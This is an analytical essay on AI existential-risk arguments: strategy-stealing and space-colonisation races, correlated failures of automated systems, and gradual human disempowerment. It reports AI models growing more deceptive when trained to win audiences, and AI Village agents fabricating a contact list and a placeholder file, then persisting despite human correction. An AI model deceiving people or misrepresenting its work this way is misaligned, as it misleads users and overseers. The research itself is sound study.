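People with good values would be at no disadvantage if they could copy whatever ruthless rivals did to gain power. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has a matching strategy for gaining about as much *flexible* influence. Influence is flexible if people can decide later what to do with it.

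The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a guaranteed method of winning. If such a method existed, the first player could make any opening move and then use it too, since an extra mark on the board is never a disadvantage.

Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. Divide the people into 99 groups, each as rich as the AI. If the AI's best plan is to build chip factories and reinvest the profits, each group can tell an aligned AI to do the same. Each group should then end up with about as much influence as the unaligned AI, so people keep about 99% of the total. They don't have to agree on what a good future looks like, because they can gather resources now and debate that later.

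Not every strategy can be copied in this way. As *The strategy-stealing assumption* points out, someone might gain influence by working with people who share their values. A majority can copy this strategy from a minority but not the reverse, because a minority has fewer potential partners. A parliament's obscure rules might also favour one set of values in a way the other side can't imitate.

Wei Dai objected that the word "assumption" makes the idea sound like a fact about the world, when it is a goal people would have to work towards. Christiano answered that he meant an assumption made for the sake of argument, and that he would welcome a better name for the goal of making it true.

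### Where copying fails

The most obvious obstacle is the time and effort that alignment takes, but Carlsmith asks which obstacles would remain if it took none.

People would still care about much besides the distant future. Suppose they hold 99% of resources and an unaligned AI holds 1%. If people use nine tenths of their share to live well now and invest the rest, while the AI invests everything, the AI makes about 9% of all investment. Christiano thought this might give unaligned AI a one-time advantage without changing the basic argument. Dai replied that a one-time advantage could still deprive humanity of much of the value it could get from the universe. Christiano was particularly worried that people would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

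Carlsmith lists several other handicaps. People who refuse to lie or steal have fewer strategies. People who want to keep biological humans alive have to protect them from threats that could leave machines unharmed, such as a plague. People who stop to ask whether a plan is wrong may lose to rivals who don't. The most efficient way to gain power might also involve something that good people want to prevent, such as a workforce that suffers.

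Caring about the other side can also be a handicap, as Dai shows with a small game in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*. There are two players, A and B, and at most one can win. Each gets 3 points for winning and nothing if both lose. A gets 2 points if B wins, but B gets nothing if A wins. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives A a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance that both lose. If A passes, B has the same choices. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

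B would press the button, because a 60% chance of 3 points is worth 1.8 and a 50% chance is worth only 1.5. A can foresee this. Pressing first is worth 1.8 to A, passing is worth 1.2 (a 60% chance of 2 points), and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders. Nobody presses the button and nothing gets destroyed, but the player who cares about more than winning loses.

Copying a rival's strategy guarantees an equal result only if one side's gain is always the other's loss. Dai thinks real races are rarely like that, because the rivals can also destroy what they are competing for. Ryan Greenblatt replied that once alignment is essentially solved, the long-run future is close to a fixed prize, with a few exceptions. Nearly all of that prize is in space, so whether it is fixed depends largely on whether a race to settle space would use up most of what the settlers want.

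### Burning the cosmic commons

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, argues that good values could lose to ruthless ones. Trying to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens, he modelled a wave of colonists that spreads outwards for a very long time. Their "seeds" land at oases, such as stars, and grow into colonies, which launch more seeds. Whoever lands first keeps the oasis, because it is hard to enforce property rights ahead of ships that travel close to the speed of light. The colonists have varied values and nobody coordinates them.

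Suppose a colony at the front can launch a million seeds. It aims carefully at nearby stars, one seed in a thousand survives, and the colony has 1,000 successors. Another colony launches earlier and sends its seeds farther, so that only one in a million survives. It has a single successor, but that successor is further ahead. Whenever colonies at the front have more than one successor on average, some of their descendants can give up a little growth for more speed and pull ahead of the rest. The front becomes stable only when

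*N* ÷ *A* = 1,

where *N* is the number of seeds a colony launches and *A* is the number it must launch for one to survive. At that point, colonies use everything they can grow to replace what they lose on the way.

So the colonists at the front mainly value whatever keeps them there, even if their ancestors set out for different reasons. A colony that stopped to build concert halls would fall behind. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists who fall behind but keep their ancestors' preferences abandon what is left and try to catch up, rather than settling down to enjoy it.

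This conclusion depends on the race lasting long enough for selection to work and on the colonists being unable to make or enforce agreements. Hanson says later work should add property rights and coordination.

### Expand first, build later

Carl Shulman replied in 2012 by imagining two civilisations that start to colonise space at about the same time. One wants to fill the universe with people who lead rich, happy lives. The other, which he called the Locusts, only wants to expand as fast as possible. He argued that the first would expand almost exactly as fast, because it could copy the Locusts until it reached the most distant galaxies and only then start to build.

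Its probes would have to carry an instruction to start building eventually. But any probe that can cross space and copy itself already needs an enormous store of technical information, and Shulman thought the instruction might add only a billionth to that. The store is a small part of a probe full of fuel and machinery, so the instruction might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the other side would be 0.01 light-years behind. Launching four days earlier would make up the difference at close to the speed of light, and a few collisions with dust would matter more.

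A disadvantage of one part in a trillion would be fatal in a race without end, but this race ends long before it could matter. If the civilisations started ten light-years apart and travelled a trillion trillion light-years, the slower one would fall a trillion light-years behind, and the Locusts would surround it. But the universe is expanding, and distant galaxies are receding too fast for anyone to reach. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018), a study of the physics of rapid settlement, puts the limit at about 15 billion light-years, even for a ship that travels at the speed of light.

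Distance also limits how far values can change during colonization. Hanson's colonists make short hops and pass through many generations, which gives selection time to change their values. Probes that fly directly from one galaxy to another would need far fewer generations. Shulman added that computers can compare several copies of an instruction and correct errors, so a probe's goals should mutate much less than an animal's genes.

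Hanson largely accepted this in a comment. He agreed that a side with a large share of the early frontier could keep a large share of the unburned resources, if it first competed as hard as everyone else and left each oasis unused until it was too far back to help in the race. But he thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is easier than finding a person with that much patience.

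He seems right about probes that already have the right instructions. Hanson's doubt applies better to the people launching the probes, who would have to agree on what the probes should eventually build, or at least on who may decide later, while less careful rivals were already on their way.

### Locusts that gain speed from burning

Shulman's reply deals with the burden of carrying a good instruction. Carlsmith's locusts have a different advantage, because they willingly destroy things that others want to keep. They might arrive in a new galaxy and burn all of it to reach the next one 1% faster. Even someone who only wanted paperclips would hate to do this, since the galaxy could have become paperclips. Two paperclip makers could agree not to burn galaxies, but locusts have no reason to agree because they want to burn things.

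A 1% advantage would matter far more than an advantage of one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light-years, it would put the locusts 100 million light-years ahead, and no realistic head start would make up for that.

But Shulman's civilisation could burn galaxies too. If burning one galaxy wins a thousand others, people who want happy worlds should also burn it. They have a reason to hold back only when the burned resources are worth more than what the extra speed would win, which happens mainly near the end, when few unclaimed galaxies remain. That stage still matters, because about half of a sphere's volume, and so a large share of the galaxies, lies in the outer fifth of its radius.

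The locusts' advantage also depends on whether burning more resources makes their probes much faster. Greenblatt thinks a very small share of resources is enough to send a huge number of probes at nearly the highest possible speed. Sandberg's calculations support him. With perfect conversion of matter into energy, one solar system could send several million kilograms of probes at about 96% of the speed of light towards every star in the reachable universe. Further gains in speed soon require much more energy. A probe at 99.9% of the speed of light needs about three and a half times as much energy as one at 99%, and arrives less than 1% sooner. Dust also becomes more dangerous at higher speeds.

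Dai accepted that extra speed may stop paying, but suggested that rivals could send more ships instead, including warships. In his simple model, two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each wins a share of the second galaxy equal to its share of the total spending. If a player spends *c* and its rival spends *d*, the player ends up with

0.5 − *c* + *c* ÷ (*c* + *d*).

When both players want to keep as much as possible, each does best to spend 0.25, half of what it owns. They then split the second galaxy equally, which they could have done without spending anything. A locust does more damage because it spends its whole 0.5. The other player's best response is to spend about 0.21, which wins only 29% of the second galaxy.

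| Rival | The player spends | Share of second galaxy | The player ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees to divide the galaxy | 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Wants to keep resources | 0.25 | 50% | 0.75 |
| Locust | 0.21 | 29% | 0.59 |

An agreement would save a quarter of what the player could have had, and rivals have a common reason to prevent this kind of loss. The rest of the loss in the last row comes from the locust's values, and no agreement can recover it. But the model assumes that more spending always wins a larger share. If a little spending is enough to send enough probes at top speed, as Greenblatt and Sandberg think, both losses shrink towards zero. Sandberg allows an exception for rivals who have reached the speed limit, since they might launch huge numbers of extra probes in the hope that one gets lucky.

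Real competitors may also be unlikely to have the values of a pure locust. When an audience member pressed him, Carlsmith admitted that his argument was "a little cheat-sy", because he had searched all possible values for the ones that would cause the most trouble. He still expects a pull toward such values, because those who come to value growth for its own sake may outcompete those who see it only as a means.

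A universe of locusts might not be worthless either. The locusts would need to be highly intelligent to build spaceships and fight one another, and if any mind clever enough to model itself is conscious, they would be conscious. Carlsmith doesn't find this very comforting, since such a world could also contain a great deal of suffering.

### Could settled worlds defend themselves?

Losing a race for empty galaxies is less serious if the slower side can keep what it has. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) argues that it probably could. An invading fleet has to cross vast distances, while the defenders have a whole star's resources, so conquering even a moderately developed colony would use more resources than it gained. Some colonists could therefore stop racing and stay. Selection at the frontier would only weakly disfavor colonies that left people behind, because a colony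 can spare a few without slowing much. The regions behind the frontier could then become active and densely populated, with values that depended on which early colonists had chosen to stay.

This differs considerably from the burned landscape of his earlier paper. But an oasis that would take too many resources to capture might still take few to destroy with long-range weapons. Sandberg suggests that defenders could deter an invasion by threatening to destroy their own resources first, so that the invader would gain nothing. He notes that this works only if the invader wants the resources, so it would not deter a locust that enjoyed the destruction.

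Carlsmith is surprised by how confidently people tell him that defence would beat attack in space. A commenter on his talk put the chance that it would at perhaps 80%, and estimated that leaving locusts unchecked would therefore lose about 20% of the future's value. The same commenter worried about vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the laws of physics that would spread from one point and destroy everything in its path. If anyone could trigger it, a small group could ruin the universe no matter how well others defended their worlds.

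Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require preventing locust-like values from arising or becoming powerful, although the control this requires is itself dangerous. Sandberg adds that people would have to agree on rules before they spread out, because colonists too far apart to influence one another can't enforce any.

### Language models that compete for an audience

An audience member suggested to Carlsmith that markets might reward good values, since firms have to please their customers. He replied that markets serve whoever has money, whatever those buyers want. Buyers may also fail to notice that a seller is dishonest.

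El and Zou tested this second weakness. They had two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real politicians and social media posts about news stories. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who each compared two messages about the same product, politician or story and chose one. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning messages. In a second version of the training, the models also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

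A larger OpenAI model, GPT-4o, then checked new messages for false or misleading claims. The results for the second version were:

| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained self | Deceptive before | Deceptive after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
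| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases. In one example, the trained model said a watch case was made of silicone, which was not in the product description, while the original model did not mention the material. But most of the increases were small. Llama wrote about three more misleading sales pitches per thousand. The largest rise was for Qwen on social media, where the rate of detected disinformation nearly tripled but stayed below 5% of posts. The paper's headline figures for sales, a 6.3-point gain and a 14% rise in deception, come from two different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3-point gain raised deception by only 5.7%.

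The gains in persuasion extended beyond the simulated audience to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. El and Zou did not test whether these people would change their minds after learning which claims were false.

Llama's social media posts became more popular and less deceptive at the same time, so a model can win more often without lying more. Even in the other cases, the experiment doesn't show that lying caused the wins, because training could have made the messages livelier and less accurate separately.

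Above all, El and Zou did not measure how much honesty handicaps a model. They trained every model only to win, so none tried equally hard to win without lying. Researchers could train two copies of a model with the same effort, penalise one of them for every false claim, and let them compete for the same customers over many rounds. If the honest copy kept up, strategy-stealing would look more plausible in markets. If it steadily lost customers even after they could check its rival's claims, good values would be a handicap there. Neither result would be much evidence about a race between galaxies, which has no customers and depends on the resources needed for speed and defence.

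## Could one shock bring down many automated systems at once?

In Paul Christiano's "bang" scenario, so many automated systems fail at once that society can't recover. The likelihood of this depends largely on whether the systems fail for the same reasons. Suppose a city relies on ten systems, for power, water, payments and so on, and each fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on a given day is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, so the city would almost certainly never see it happen. But if all the failures come from one flaw that the ten systems share, they could all fail together on up to 1% of days, or three or four times a year.

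Even a rare shared cause makes simultaneous failure much more likely. If only one failure in a hundred comes from a flaw that all ten systems share, they all fail together on about 0.01% of days, or once every 27 years. Adding an eleventh system with the same flaw would not make these failures less frequent.

Systems can also fail together because one failure sets off the next. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow called a system *tightly coupled* if its parts affect one another so quickly, and with so little slack, that trouble spreads before people can act. A power grid is tightly coupled because when one line fails, its load moves to other lines within seconds and may overload them too. A postal sorting office has more slack, since letters can pile up until someone repairs a broken machine. Perrow thought that tightly coupled systems that are also very complex will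 have serious accidents from time to time, however careful their operators are.

### Three failures and how people recovered

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 began with one large sale. *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, by staff from America's two main market regulators, found that a fund manager had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on a share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. As prices plunged, many firms' software automatically stopped trading, and some shares in large companies sold for a cent. The crash briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value, according to *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents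 in financial markets.

The fall in futures probably stopped because the exchange's software automatically paused trading for five seconds. CME Group, which runs the exchange, reports that futures stopped falling at that moment, while shares, which had no such pause, kept falling. CME had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the investigators also found that prices steadied after the pause. Most shares recovered within about twenty minutes, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at absurd prices. None of the programs had to malfunction for the crash to happen. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* argues that AI can also create danger even when every component behaves as intended.

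Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading, nearly ruined itself in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the stock market regulator, explains how. A technician had copied new software to seven of the eight servers that sent out Knight's orders but missed the eighth. The new software reused a switch that had once turned on an old program, and on the eighth server the switch still did so. Knight had stopped using that program in 2003, and in 2005 it had moved the code that told the program when an order was complete, so the eighth server kept trading long after it had filled its customers' orders.

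Knight's staff had received 97 automatic emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off the old program on those as well. Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks to fill 212 customer orders. It was buying and selling so much that the damage spread to other traders. In 37 stocks, it accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%. Knight lost more than $460 million. It survived because its staff eventually stopped the orders and investors provided new money. IBTimes UK's *Knight Capital Fined for $460m NYSE Trading Glitch* quotes the company as saying the money had "restored" its liquidity.

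The CrowdStrike outage spread much further. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows computers, and on 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one part of the software was built to read 21 pieces of information but another part supplied only 20, so computers crashed when they tried to read the missing one. The company's tests missed the mismatch because they accepted anything in the 21st place. CrowdStrike also sent the update out widely without first trying it on a small group of customers.

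CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then the update had affected 8.5 million computers. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Doan and Day's *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1%* (2024), but many of them belonged to companies that run critical services. Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights in five days, according to Raconteur. The repair was easy and, according to GeekWire, involved starting the computer in safe mode and deleting one file. But TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* notes that someone had to do this by hand on each machine unless the organisation could automate it. Ten days after the update, about 99% of the usual number of computers were back online. The update did not affect Mac or Linux computers,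 or Windows computers that were switched off during those 78 minutes.

### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

All three failures involved ordinary software. AI could make such failures more common if companies replace many different programs, and many different people, with a few similar models. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, an academic paper from July 2026, warns that critical services may come to depend on a handful of cloud and model providers. It also expects AI agents from different firms to settle on similar strategies without any agreement. By contrast, it says, human behaviour is only ever correlated on purpose. That is clearly too strong, since bank runs happen without anyone organising them, but AI models might still be more alike than people are.

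*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. Among 71 models that each answered 14,042 questions, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. Among 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of which had more answer options than those in the first set, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

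Random guessing is a fairly weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people fall for them too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, published in May 2026, allows a comparison with people. It tested versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between two models' errors, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. Human forecasters usually score between 0.1 and 0.3. These human figures come from earlier research on other questions, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is large. Removing questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data hardly changed the result.

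Companies often hope to catch mistakes by asking several models and taking the majority answer. This failed in an October 2026 test of 15 models on Colombian law, where the majority was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5% (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, 2026). For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the models that were wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time, so they often outvoted those that were right.

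Buying models from different companies may help less than it seems. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, gave true and false claims to 15 models whose developers let anyone download them. In their main comparison, which read each model's judgement from its internal activity, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' judgements, it rose slightly. If two models each accept a false claim with probability *p*, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, then both accept it with probability

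*p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*).

The first term is what chance alone would produce, and the second comes from shared weaknesses. Some invented error rates show how the two interact:

| Each model's error rate | Correlation | Both wrong | Share of one model's errors that the other also makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% | 42% |
| 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% | 33% |
| 5% | 0.36 | 2.0% | 39% |
| 5% | 0.60 | 3.1% | 62% |

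Halving the error rate reduces joint failures more here than switching to a different model family. Better models can fail together less often even if their errors become more alike, as in the last row. But a second model then catches only 38% of the first one's mistakes, down from 58% in the first row, so joint mistakes may become harder to notice as models improve.

AI systems that make the same mistakes might do more harm in financial markets than elsewhere, because traders who make the same mistake push prices in the same direction. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* found that capable models from two different companies behaved more alike than weak models from the same company. When the AI agents received misleading information, the market's errors were five to seven times as large as with random noise alone. Real markets also have rules and adaptable traders, which could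 make the effect smaller or larger.

These studies measure whether models give the same wrong answer, not whether they fail at the same time. For that to happen, the models would all have to face a situation they misjudge, such as a war or an unfamiliar kind of cyberattack. The studies do show that a second AI system may be a poor backup in such a situation. *Scaling Sameness*, from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, adds that this kind of failure can look like success, because AI systems that agree on a wrong answer appear to have checked one another's work. It suggests treating unanimous agreement in unfamiliar situations as a possible warning sign.

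Errors can also spread from one AI system to another. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Australian government commissioned and published in August, describes a case from the AI Village. In this public experiment, models from several companies work together. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. A Claude model looked for the list and created an empty file with a suitable name, which the other agents took as proof that the list existed. They searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

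Mixing models from different companies did not prevent this. Reid and colleagues recommend recording where each file came from, checking the final result against the original task, and saving earlier states so that people can roll back the whole system. These measures are easiest when one organisation runs all the agents. When agents from many organisations interact on the open internet, nobody has the authority to roll everything back.

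Some writers think the danger of uniformity is exaggerated. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) warns against a quick comparison with farming, where planting a single crop risks losing the whole harvest. It finds that the common objections to using one algorithm for every decision of a certain type either fail or are not decisive. But those objections concern matters such as whether the same people get rejected everywhere, not whether everything might break at once. Uniformity can even help with repairs, since CrowdStrike's customers all needed the same fix.

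### From an outage to a catastrophe

People recovered from all three failures because they could stop the faulty systems, restore working ones, or make repairs by hand. An outage could become an existential catastrophe only if AI took away these options nearly everywhere.

| | How it helped before | What could prevent it | Possible fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | The exchange paused trading, and Knight halted its orders | Stopping does as much harm as the fault, as in a power grid | A simple, slower mode that keeps essential services going |
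| Restoring | Exchanges cancelled trades, and technicians deleted a file | Every version has the flaw, or the repair tools need the failed systems | Offline copies of older software that doesn't use AI |
| Working by hand | Technicians went from computer to computer | Too few people still have the skills | Staff who regularly do the work without AI |

Restoring systems after a failure may be the hardest step with AI. CrowdStrike's engineers could trace their 2024 outage to one faulty file, but the cause of a model's misjudgement may be spread across billions of numbers that nobody can interpret. Going back to an earlier model may not help either, because models from the same company tend to make the same mistakes. Rule-based software is a better fallback because it should at least fail for different reasons.

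The number of people who can do repairs matters too. Suppose each of the 8.5 million computers in the CrowdStrike outage took a technician 15 minutes to fix. The work would total about 2.1 million hours, and 50,000 technicians working eight hours a day would finish in less than six days. If companies had replaced nine tenths of those technicians with AI that was also out of order, the rest would need more than seven weeks. The danger grows when repairs take longer than supplies last. Airlines could probably survive a seven-week delay, but a hospital with a week's fuel for its generator could not.

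Survivors of even a terrible outage could probably rebuild, unless influence-seeking AI systems exploited the breakdown or, as Atoosa Kasirzadeh fears, earlier damage had left society too weak. Otherwise, a permanent collapse would require a failure across almost the whole world, including places that still grow food and pump water without much automation. The evidence on shared errors doesn't come close to showing that this would happen. The outage in Christiano's story therefore seems more plausible than the failure to recover from it.

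Fallbacks already work for smaller shocks. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reported in *CrowdStrike outage* that the incident caused minimal harm to consumers. Firms benefited from having rehearsed severe disruptions, including the loss of several important services at once. Some firms considered buying devices with different operating systems, and others noted the need to keep contact details offline. The FCA also warned that firms increasingly depend on suppliers it doesn't regulate, whose problems were the leading cause of the incidents firms reported between 2022 and 2023. Since March 2025, its rules have required firms to be able to keep important services running through "severe but plausible" disruptions such as this outage. Regulators may not count the loss of every major AI model as plausible.

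Switching off AI for a few days in a port, a hospital or part of a power grid would directly test how much people depend on it, measured by how long they took to restore essential services. This would show whether staff still know how to do the work, and whether a supposedly independent backup relies on the same model. It could also uncover circular dependencies, such as engineers needing the phone network to restart the power grid when the phone network needs power. Repeating the test every year would show whether recovery was getting slower. If recovery always took much less time than supplies lasted, even as automation increased, Christiano's bang would look considerably less likely. Recovery times that grew each year would give people the early warning that he fears they might never get.

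These tests carry some risk. In October 2011, Knight Capital ran a weekend disaster-recovery test, and one of its trading desks was still using the test data when the market opened on Monday. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It then changed the system responsible but, according to the SEC, did not broadly review whether its other systems could send out mistaken orders. Ten months later, another of its systems sent out mistaken orders.

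A local test can also make recovery look too easy. A port that loses its AI for a weekend can borrow staff from a nearby port and order spare parts from a working factory. In a worldwide failure, the other port and the factory would face the same failure, so the test's organisers should count how often people ask for outside help.

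## Do people keep influence when their work is no longer needed?

Even a society that recovered from every outage could slowly lose control if its institutions stopped responding to people once they no longer needed people's work. This is the main fear behind gradual disempowerment. People have other sources of influence, since they can own companies, elect governments and go to court without having a job. It is less clear whether these rights would last on their own, or whether they have lasted only because the people who hold them could also strike, quit or refuse to fight.

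### Ownership and votes

If machines do all the work, all income goes to whoever owns the machines, and at first every owner will be a person. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises a version of this argument from an essay on the blog No Set Gauge. In it, AI takes over every job, including founding companies, and gives everyone about equally good investment advice. Everyone's savings then grow at the same rate, so today's inequality would last forever, but people would still own everything.

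Most people own very little, though. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on the economist Philip Trammell's blog, notes that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth at all and that 42% held no shares in 2022. It measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In America, the coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and apparently over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The highest income coefficient recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If all income came from capital, ownership would protect only a small minority, and everyone else would need to use their votes to get a share of that income.

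The essay argues that redistribution should get easier while democracy lasts, because governments will no longer have to let people keep high earnings as a reward for hard work. Voters also tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. The main practical difficulty is that capital can move abroad. Suppose an investor has the same amount in two countries, one of them raises its taxes, and the investor puts all new earnings into the other. At a return of 5% a year, it takes nearly a decade for the low-tax country to hold twice as much as the high-tax one. At 100%, which is conceivable if robots build robots, it takes less than a year.

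All of this assumes that democracy would last, which many people doubt. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have argued that democracy spread because industrialisation gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could easily organise. The AI researcher Ben Garfinkel and others have concluded that if AI takes away workers' economic power, they will lose their political power too.

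The last step is the weak one, because people may be able to keep a right without the power they needed to win it. Once parties, courts and army officers have built their careers around elections, abolishing elections is difficult and dangerous for whoever tries. But the state still needs the work of all these people. The objection is therefore good for a half-automated economy but much weaker for a country that has also automated its army and civil service.

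*Capital in the 22nd Century* suggests that people who are no longer needed for production could still hold power through their ability to destroy things. AI may spread that ability widely, for example by making it easier to engineer a virus. The essay also compares political power to physical fitness. People used to get fit by working, and now that they sit at desks they go to the gym. Societies might likewise find a deliberate way to keep power widely shared. But relying on threats to release a virus would give the most influence to the most reckless people, and it would give a government with robot police a strong reason to watch everyone.

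### How owners could lose without losing their rights

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that people could keep their property rights and still lose control of the economy. Millidge starts with Europe's landowning aristocracies, which held most of the capital and controlled the government when the Industrial Revolution began. Within one or two centuries they had little or no influence, even in countries that had no political revolution.

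Millidge gives several reasons. The most profitable capital changed from land to factories and railways, and much of the growth went to new firms that the old owners had no stake in. Landowners understood farming well enough to charge their tenants nearly everything a field could yield, but they didn't know what a factory on the same field might earn, so the industrialist kept most of the extra earnings. He expects something similar if people lend capital to AI systems whose business they can't understand. The systems would keep part of the gains, reinvest it and become owners themselves.

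To see how quickly this could work, suppose people own everything at first, the economy keeps doubling, and people capture a share *k* of the growth that their capital produces. After *n* doublings, their share of all wealth is

((1 + *k*) ÷ 2)^*n*.

If incumbents capture 99% of the growth, they still own 95% of everything after ten doublings, when the economy is about a thousand times as large. If they capture half, they own less than 6%, though they are 58 times richer than at the start. Millidge thinks incumbents probably capture less than half today. He accepts that people might live in great abundance while their share shrinks towards zero. He expects their political power on Earth to last longer than their economic power.

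The premise that the missing share goes to machines is doubtful. The share that landowners failed to capture went to other people, and today it goes mostly to the founders and staff of new companies. AI can collect it only if AI can own things, and Tom Davidson has questioned why anyone would allow that. Millidge himself sees little commercial reason to build fully independent AI agents when obedient ones are available. He wants to prevent AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves financially. One reader doubted that companies would hold back from building independent agents, since employees are worth more if they can pursue long-term goals.

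Millidge argues that people could lose control to AI managers even if AI owned nothing. Shareholders who have spread their money over hundreds of firms know little about any one of them, and managers can usually do as they like unless things go badly wrong. AI managers would be faster and better informed than any shareholder, so people might remain owners on paper long after they had stopped making the decisions. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on Millidge's essay, *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, replied that reliable alignment would remove this problem. Owners would then be like aristocrats who had, along with a given share of the land, the same share of all industrialists and workers devoted to making them richer. That seems right, but it means that ownership protects people only if their AI really serves them.

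### Aristocrats and serfs

Other commenters disputed the history. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, which suggests that ownership protected them rather well. Another answered that this counts only the survivors. Nobles made up perhaps 3 to 4 million of the 170 to 190 million people in eighteenth-century Europe, and most of their descendants don't live on rent from land.

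Both could be right, because Britain's great landowners lost political power but many stayed rich. In 1909 the House of Lords, where they sat, rejected a budget that taxed land and high incomes. Two years later Parliament took away the Lords' power to block such laws, so they could no longer decide how the country taxed them. This precedent offers some hope that people could live comfortably in an automated economy, but little that they would stay in charge.

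History also suggests that being needed is not enough to give people influence. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population in the fourteenth century and made the survivors' work more valuable. In England, wages rose and serfdom slowly disappeared, although the government tried to hold wages down by law. In much of eastern Europe, landowners eventually dealt with the shortage of workers by tying peasants to the land. Slaves had little influence even though their owners needed their work. Work seems to give people influence when they can refuse to do it, which depends partly on laws that others may write.

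### States that live on oil

A government with enough oil income can fund itself without taxing its citizens' work, so oil states offer some evidence about how automation might affect politics. Michael Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that countries more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that low taxes and generous spending make citizens less likely to demand a say in government, and that oil money also pays for security forces.

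Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) disputed the claim that oil and minerals push countries towards dictatorship in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* Oil states may differ from other countries for reasons unrelated to oil, such as a longer history of weak government. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed countries over long periods to see whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. They found no general move towards dictatorship, and in some tests democracy improved.

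Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that oil's effect changed in the 1970s, and that looking at the longer period hid this. Before then, foreign companies took much of the profit. Afterwards, governments nationalised the oil and kept the money, and oil did make a change to democracy less likely. This fits the bargaining argument, which is about who pays for the state rather than about oil. An experiment by Laura Paler in Indonesia, published in 2013, supports the argument on a small scale. People encouraged to think of the local budget as their own taxes were more willing to monitor it than people who thought of it as a windfall.

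Overall, the evidence suggests that oil money does more to help existing autocracies survive than to destroy established democracies. Norway, for example, found a lot of oil in 1969 and remained a democracy.

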